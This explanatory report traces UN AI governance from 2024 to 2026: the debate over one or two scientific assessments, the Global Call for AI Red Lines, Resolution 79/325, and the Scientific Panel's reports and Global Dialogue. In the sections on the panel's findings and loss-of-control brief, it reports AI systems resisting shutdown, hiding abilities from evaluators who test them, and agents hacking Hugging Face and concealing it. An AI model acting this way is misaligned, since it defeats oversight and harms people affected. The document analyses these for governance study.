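*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), published three weeks before the final report, argued for two separate reports. The paper followed a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and the Oxford Martin School, and responded to the Advisory Body's interim proposals and to drafts of the Global Digital Compact. Its 24 authors did not necessarily agree on every point.

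They wanted the UN to publish a broad assessment of AI's benefits and risks every few years, with governments involved in writing it. They also wanted independent scientists to report at least once a year on advanced AI alone. Another organisation would host the scientists and continue the work Bengio had begun for the Bletchley countries.

Speed was a major reason for the split. Pouget and colleagues used the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as their model for the UN report. Representatives of 195 governments approve each of the panel's summaries line by line, and a full cycle takes five to seven years. On that schedule, an assessment begun when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 would appear between late 2027 and late 2029. That delay may be acceptable for a study of how AI affects employment, but the assessment would come too late to warn about the next generation of models.

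Independence also mattered because much of the best information about frontier systems belongs to companies or appears outside peer-reviewed journals, so scientists need freedom to judge what to trust. They also have to make forecasts, and governments might bargain over the wording. Critics have accused the climate panel of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of compromise.

One argument for still involving governments is that it gives a report legitimacy. Ministers who have approved a finding can't easily dismiss it later, and the officials who negotiate it get to know the science and each other. The Bletchley countries' report lacked that legitimacy because only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich, and the British government set the rules by itself. Ireland's representative objected that the interim edition was "excessively negative".

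The last worry was that a report covering every AI issue could reduce catastrophic risk to a few cautious paragraphs, much as the Advisory Body's final report did. But a report only about advanced AI might look like an attempt to put rich countries' fears first, and governments that mainly wanted access to the technology might ignore it.

Pouget and colleagues warned against a purely scientist-led UN process. They thought it might dilute the material on AI risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The Advisory Body then recommended a quite similar process. Governments could discuss its panel's reports in the policy dialogue, but the mandate gave them no part in writing or approving the reports.

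The Advisory Body's members named both the climate panel and the UN's committee on atomic radiation as precedents. Their design is closer to that of the radiation committee, whose scientists report without needing governments to approve the text. Pouget and colleagues doubted that the radiation committee's model would suit AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions. Still, the members' design has an advantage over the climate panel's, because experts who don't need line-by-line approval can publish every year.

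The plan for two reports had its own difficulty, which was finding a host for the second. Pouget and colleagues rated three candidates:

| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Resistance to political disputes | Global inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD, a group of mostly rich countries | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
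| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

None of these institutions was strong on everything. The safety institutes had technical staff and contacts in the companies, but China did not belong to their network. The International Science Council, which brings together scientific bodies from many countries, relied on funding for individual projects. Pouget and colleagues conceded that if only one report were possible, the UN would probably be the best place for it.

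After governments agreed in September 2024 to create a panel, some of the discussion turned to how one panel could do both jobs. *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a design, drawing on experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and climate change. Robert Trager had also been a core contributor to the paper that recommended two reports. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), from the same Oxford institute, proposed four working groups within the panel. One would assess the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, and the others would cover AI's effects, access to the technology and sustainable development.

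This would guarantee that some of the panel's experts worked on frontier systems. It would also keep rights, development and safety in the same institution, so no group of countries could complain that the UN had ignored its main concern. But the working groups would still share a budget and a secretariat, so governments that disliked one working group's findings could pressure the whole panel.

Another question was who would gather the evidence. Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) described a cheaper method, in which national governments collect and analyze most of the data and the UN compiles the results. The World Health Organization monitors epidemic risks this way. The method could work well for hospital errors or lost jobs, which occur everywhere. For frontier AI, the panel would depend on the few governments that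 have leading developers, and those governments might want to protect their companies. Pouget and colleagues instead suggested that trusted intermediaries receive confidential data from companies and remove sensitive details before scientists use it.

Bengio continued to lead the international safety report, and a United Nations press briefing shows that by July 2026 he was also co-chair of the UN's Scientific Panel, which produces a separate report. Pouget and colleagues had recommended sharing experts, but they also warned that some governments might reject the UN's findings if these relied too heavily on the specialist report. Having Bengio in both roles makes it easier to share experts, but it also makes such a rejection more likely.

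The case for a separate report seems stronger the more speed matters. Bengio told UN News (2026) that AI was outpacing "both scientific understanding and governments’ ability to adapt", and even an annual report can be out of date within months. A specialist report can also influence governments that had no part in it. Pouget and colleagues gave the example of the Stern Review, a 2006 British study of the economics of climate change that the UN later used in its own work. But an outside report can't make reluctant governments feel responsible for its conclusions. If their distrust is the main obstacle to action, the slower process may be worth the wait.

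### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025, a year after the final report, Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines in a speech to the General Assembly. The Future Society, the French Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley had coordinated the call. More than 200 politicians, scientists and other public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, signed it at its launch. They wanted governments to agree on clear, verifiable red lines by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement.

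Except on autonomous weapons, the Advisory Body had left prohibitions on dangerous AI to footnotes and future discussion, and it had not recommended an institution to enforce them. The best-known signatories of the call included Bengio, his fellow computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos. Neither these four nor Ressa had served on the Advisory Body.

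The organisers did not insist on a particular list, but their suggestions included bans on AI systems that design biological weapons or copy themselves without permission, and on mass surveillance and social scoring. The call combined prohibitions that safety researchers and human rights groups had often requested separately. Seven months earlier, Bello had proposed a narrower list that covered self-replication or self-improvement, power seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception, but did not mention surveillance.

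A broad list of red lines can attract more supporters, but the different bans would need different kinds of enforcement. An inspector of frontier laboratories could enforce a ban on a behaviour such as a system copying itself, because developers can test for it before release. Laboratory tests cannot reveal how a police force plans to use face recognition, so enforcing a ban on such a use would require courts or regulators with power over the police.

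The organisers left the list open, which also let governments decide what to give up. China might accept a ban on AI-designed pathogens more readily than one on mass surveillance, and an agreement that covered only pathogens would disappoint many of the people who had signed. Starting with the easier bans could still be sensible. China and the United States had already agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, which suggests that rivals can accept a narrow ban when the danger is obvious to both.

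The American government opposed anything broader. Days after Ressa's speech, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI". By early December 2026, with less than a month until the signatories' deadline, governments had not agreed on a general set of red lines.

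## Which of the reports' priorities carried over into the UN's new AI bodies?

Governments created the scientific panel and the policy dialogue that the Advisory Body had recommended, but gave them less to do. They left out the sharing of information about AI incidents, excluded military uses, and made human rights one of seven discussion topics instead of a purpose of the dialogue. Their resolution does not mention loss of control, but the panel's scientists chose it as the subject of their first special report, in September 2026. The UN's new bodies have so far written about loss of control more directly than the Advisory Body did in its final report.

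### The fate of the seven recommendations

| Recommendation | Outcome by late 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Adopted, with changes | It has 40 members and published its first report in July 2026 |
| Policy dialogue | Altered | It meets once a year instead of twice, and has no role in sharing incidents |
| Standards exchange | Altered | Standards organisations opened a shared database themselves in 2025 |
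| Capacity network | Stalled | The General Assembly encouraged UN agencies to cooperate on training but created no network |
| Global fund | Stalled | It was still a proposal in July 2026 |
| Data framework | Dropped | A UN working group is discussing data governance in general |
| AI office | Altered | An existing UN technology office does some of the work |

UN member states agreed in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. They negotiated the terms until August 2025, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*.

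These two proposals were also among the cheapest. The global fund needed large donations. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) still described the fund as a proposal by Guterres that "may help" countries pool the money and computing power needed to develop AI.

The UN has an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies rather than a new AI office. It grew out of the technology envoy's office and covers digital policy generally. According to a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the office coordinates the panel's secretariat with staff from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. The press release does not name the UN human rights office.

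### What the General Assembly changed

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (A/RES/79/325), which governments adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025, sets the rules for both bodies. Panel members serve three years in a personal capacity. They publish one summary report a year, present it at the dialogue, and update the Assembly up to twice a year. The dialogue lasts up to two days and is open to governments and "all relevant stakeholders". Its co-chairs write a summary of each meeting, so delegates don't have to negotiate a text.

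| Subject | Recommendations 1 and 2 | Resolution 79/325 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the panel | Capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, with quarterly digests on AI for development | Opportunities, risks and impacts, based on existing research |
| Human rights | Part of the dialogue's purpose, but not in the panel's mandate | One of the dialogue's seven topics, but not in the panel's mandate |
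| Safety | Managing risks, as part of good practice | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and "robust human oversight" are dialogue topics |
| Loss of control | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Military uses | Not excluded | Excluded from the work of both bodies |
| Incidents | Governments would voluntarily share those that overwhelmed their agencies | Not mentioned |
| New risks | Ad hoc reports | Thematic briefs "as it deems necessary" |

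#### Human rights and safety

In the final report, good practice was meant to further the "respect, protection and fulfilment" of human rights. The resolution replaces "fulfilment" with "promotion". A government may have to pass laws and pay for services to fulfil a right, but it can promote one by speaking in support of it. The change probably matters little, since the forum can't impose obligations on anyone.

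Under the resolution, the dialogue's main aims are to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and to close digital divides, and human rights come fifth on its list of topics. The Assembly also left out the Advisory Body's idea that international law should guide the panel's choice of risks. But listing human rights as a separate topic gives grounds for a session on them, which a general phrase about good practice would not have done.

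Safe and secure systems are first on the same list, and transparency, accountability and human oversight are sixth. A delegate could raise loss of control under either heading. The Advisory Body had suggested two more specific topics for early discussion, risk thresholds and the safety frameworks that companies publish, but the Assembly mentioned neither.

#### The military exclusion

The exclusion of military AI became broader during negotiations. An early June 2025 draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) used "non-military domain" only to describe the Global Digital Compact's commitments. The 24 June draft applied the limit to the resolution itself, and the 17 July draft extended it to everything the panel and the dialogue would do.

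The panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI, which leaves autonomous weapons to the separate talks in Geneva. But armed forces buy general-purpose models from some of the same companies as everyone else, and losing control of a military system could be especially dangerous. The panel's members also treat military misuse of chemical and biological technology as outside their mandate. They can still study misuse by terrorists or criminals, which they listed among the subjects where the evidence is too thin for confident conclusions.

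#### Incidents and new risks

Governments can still describe AI incidents to each other in the dialogue, since it is meant for sharing "lessons learned". But nobody is responsible for collecting or comparing these reports, and an annual meeting would be a slow way to spread a warning. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, observes in its summary that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. That is a good argument for the clause that governments had left out a year earlier.

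The panel kept its power to report on new risks, although the resolution's wording is ambiguous. The resolution provides for one annual report "including thematic briefs", which could mean the briefs belong in that report. The members have read this as permission to publish briefs separately whenever a subject seems urgent. No UN office has to approve what they write.

However, they can only review existing research, and their annual report must be "non-prescriptive". They also have no right to question a company or inspect its systems, so they depend on what developers and outside evaluators choose to publish.

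The Assembly's rules on conflicts of interest improved on the Advisory Body's plan. Candidates for the panel must disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they are nominated, and members must keep disclosing them. At most two members may share a nationality or an employer. European rights groups had asked the UN to publish the disclosures, but the resolution does not require it to.

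### Appointing the panel

Guterres recommended 40 people for the panel, and the General Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel, which has two American members, an overreach of the UN's mandate. The objection came late, since no country had forced a vote on the resolution creating the panel six months earlier.

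Guterres presented the panel as a service to countries with less technology, saying it would let all governments "engage on an equal footing" (Euronews, 2026). A week later, at an AI summit in New Delhi, he asked for "less hype, less fear" and said the panel aimed to "make human control a technical reality", according to AFP's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026). The resolution had not given the panel a purpose connected with loss of control, but Guterres did so before it first met.

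The panel publishes its members' names and countries but doesn't sort them by field. Judging by their careers, about three-quarters are computer scientists or engineers, many of whom work on subjects such as language processing or data analysis. A rough division of the members with a clear connection to one of the three concerns would be:

- **Rights and ethics:** about five, including Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's rights online, and Aleksandra Korolova, who works on privacy and discrimination by algorithms.
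- **Development:** about six, including Vukosi Marivate, who works on language technology for African languages, and Bilal Mateen, who works on AI in health care.
- **Safety:** two, Bengio and Qinghua Lu, an Australian specialist in AI engineering.

Several of the panel's 40 members fit more than one group. None is known chiefly as a human rights lawyer, and none had served on the Advisory Body.

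Judging by these numbers, safety would be a minor subject, but the members elected Bengio as one of their two co-chairs. The other, Maria Ressa, had announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Bengio had signed. That appeal combined both camps' demands, so the co-chairs do not divide into one for human rights and one for catastrophic risk.

A panel like this also has to satisfy both scientists and governments. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by a former negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, calls this balance fragile. Governments need assessments that account for political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. Under the Assembly's design, governments control who joins the panel but not what it finds. This protects the science fairly well, but gives a government that voted against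 the panel an easy reason to ignore it.

### The preliminary report

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July. The members relied on *Governing AI for Humanity* to justify treating the UN as the main forum for risks of this scale. They also reused much of its disclaimer.

At the launch, the co-chairs stressed different dangers. Bengio said science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". Ressa warned that "the forces driving AI forward are not the forces that will deliver its benefits", as Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported.

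Human rights get somewhat more space in the report than loss of control. They share a three-page chapter with information and democracy, and have their own section among the main findings. Loss of control is the first item in the section on AI agents and the subject of two of the six key points in a three-page chapter on security, systems and the environment, but it has no chapter or section of its own. The other four key points cover cyberattacks, fake media, environmental damage and the vulnerability of poorer countries.

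#### What it found about control

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI used much stronger language about loss of control than the Advisory Body did in its final report. In its executive summary, the panel wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking". It added that AI systems in laboratories had broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and that the gap between capabilities and risk management could lead to catastrophic outcomes.

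The members also explained why testing might not reveal the danger. Some models can tell when they are being tested. A model that can also deceive people might hide a dangerous ability during the test, even if the evaluators follow their procedure correctly. Its developer would then release it, or give it more freedom, because of the reassuring result. AI's growing role in AI research makes this worse because it may speed up the development of systems that can outsmart their evaluators.

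The Advisory Body had observed that nobody could fully control AI's outputs, but had not described how safety tests could fail. A regulator could use the panel's account to decide what to ask a developer, such as whether anyone had checked if the model behaved differently when it did not detect a test.

#### What it found about rights

The panel was also more specific about human rights law. It cited four articles of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights when discussing election interference, such as fake recordings of politicians. The articles cover privacy, freedom of thought, freedom of expression and participation in public affairs. This is close to what David Kaye had asked the Advisory Body to do, although the panel did not say which institution should hear complaints.

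The panel described human rights impact assessments as a promising approach. The Advisory Body had discussed them in its interim report but then left them out of its recommendations. The panel cited an analysis of more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities, which researchers had used to develop a practical method for such assessments. It also gave children far more attention than any other group, citing an estimate that people had turned images of 1.2 million children in 11 countries into sexualised deepfakes.

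Much of the chapter on human rights is about persuasion and disinformation. Discrimination gets only brief mentions, and none of the report's case studies examines software that helps officials decide on welfare, asylum claims or arrests. One reason is that the members focused mainly on general-purpose models, while many of the systems that worry rights groups are built for a single task.

The panel's report defines AI as machine systems that perceive, learn and act. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, technology writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) argued that this definition leaves out the people who develop and train these systems, and that policies based on it would too. The panel did write elsewhere that design and deployment decisions are the main causes of harm, a sentence Salvaggio praised, and no definition can cover everything. Still, the criticism is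 relevant to remedies, because a person seeking one has to identify who is responsible.

### The brief on loss of control

In July, the panel listed possible subjects for its thematic briefs, including the environment, child safety and whether governance measures work. The list did not include loss of control. But after it became public that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, the panel devoted its first brief, published on 21 September, to that incident.

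In a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, Bengio said researchers had long identified three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory.

The conditions matter because they call for different responses. The incident's obvious lesson was that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity. That problem concerns the agents' surroundings, and a company can fix it with better barriers. The panel was more worried about the agents' goals. If training produces agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done, better barriers will work only until an agent is capable enough to get around them.

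The members reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments, but made no recommendations. They did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was or when it might happen. They suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security, a strong phrase for a UN body because collective security is the Security Council's job.

The brief shows the value of letting the panel choose its own subjects, since an annual report would not have covered the incident until 2027. The drawback of this speed was that the members relied on disclosures by the two companies and an investigation by METR, and published their text before anyone had edited it.

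#### A dispute about responsibility

*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) made the most detailed criticism. Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist, had been a member of the Advisory Body. The three argued that OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced its rules weakly, so the agents did what they had been built to do. In their view, the panel treated a company's misconduct as a technical problem with the model. They also objected to language that attributes motives to software, such as the statement that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward.

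They would have preferred to rely on liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one causes. Courts can apply it without settling whether extinction is plausible, so governments would not need to base their case on a disputed prediction. The panel had noted that it is hard to prove what caused a harm, to define reasonable care, and to make a single firm pay for very large losses.

Tucker and colleagues are right that a company remains responsible for an agent it has trained and released, but this doesn't conflict with the panel's explanation. When a developer rewards one thing and wants another, the agent may pursue what was rewarded, which most researchers call misalignment. A court could hold OpenAI liable for this mistake. Liability applies mostly after harm has occurred, so it can discourage carelessness but can't compensate anyone for a harm that is permanent or larger than the company's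 assets.

Others concerned with human rights also saw the brief as useful. *When AI Agents Cross the Line* (2026), from Lebanon's National Human Rights Commission, treats human control and human rights as connected and presents the panel's findings as a warning about both. The Advisory Body had never explicitly connected the two.

### The first Global Dialogue

Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, co-chaired the dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Advisory Body had complained that most countries had no part in AI governance, and the dialogue largely addressed that complaint, at least in attendance.

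Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reported that Amandeep Gill, the UN technology envoy, had called the Global Dialogue a "dialogue of dialogues", meant to complement existing forums without centralising governance. Guterres used stronger language in his opening speech, saying that somebody was running an experiment on societies "without a plan, and without consent", according to UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*. IISD, a research institute that covers UN meetings, listed his four priorities as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Human rights were not a separate priority, though red lines could protect them.

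The programme gave safety and human rights equal time, but eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* shows them both in the same three hours on the second day, so a country with one delegate had to choose between them. The overlap was presumably accidental, but it separated the people who most needed to hear each other.

Human rights seem to have influenced the outcome more than frontier risk did. CADE listed the recurring themes in the co-chairs' summary as AI divides, capacity, the protection of human rights and children, and international cooperation. Loss of control was not on that list. Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI* reports that the coalition, an alliance of 41 countries, also asked for AI governance to be firmly anchored in international human rights law. The wording is almost the same as that of guiding principle 5.

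In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, rights groups praised the co-chairs but asked for historically under-represented groups to have a meaningful part in the next meeting, and for all its discussions to start from human rights standards. The Global Network Initiative also reported that, at a separate gathering in Geneva that week, the UN human rights office's technology project and BSR, a sustainable business network, began work on building human rights checks into the design of AI products.

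The Geneva meeting took place before OpenAI's disclosures and the panel's brief, so the next meeting may treat loss of control differently. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's next annual report is due for that second dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. The meeting's co-chairs must also consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities. This will be harder than writing a summary because governments will have to decide which priorities come first. The General Assembly can then reconsider the terms of both bodies in its session starting in September 2027.

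### Working alongside the International AI Safety Report

Another international review of the science, besides the UN panel's, is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio has led since the Bletchley summit. The latest edition, the 2026 report, came out in February. It covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, mainly subjects such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. It leaves out bias, privacy and copyright, which had sections in the 2024 edition, and lists the UN panel among the assessments that cover broader concerns.

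This is roughly the arrangement that some safety researchers had wanted when they argued over the scope of a UN panel. The specialists can examine frontier systems in detail without having to cover agriculture and schools. Governments that care most about rights or development have a report that gives those subjects substantial attention. The UN panel can also bring the specialists' findings to countries that had no part in the Bletchley process. The panel cited the safety report for several important points, including that policymakers need evidence before acting but may get it too late.

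The division is already blurred, since the panel's first brief is about a frontier risk. Some overlap is useful, because a government that distrusts one report might accept the other. But the reports are not independent, because Bengio leads both projects and the panel relies partly on the safety report's conclusions. A warning that appears in both is therefore weaker confirmation than it might seem.

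Neither the UN panel nor the safety report seriously assesses military AI, which is outside the panel's mandate and is not the report's subject. Neither looks closely at simpler, single-purpose systems either, since the safety report covers only general-purpose AI and the panel has so far concentrated on it. The panel could cover single-purpose systems in a later brief, because its mandate includes all non-military AI.

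The UN also has no AI incident register and no power to demand information from developers, and more research would not fill these gaps. When another company's agents escape their restrictions, the panel can explain what happened only if the company, or an evaluator it has given access, publishes the details.
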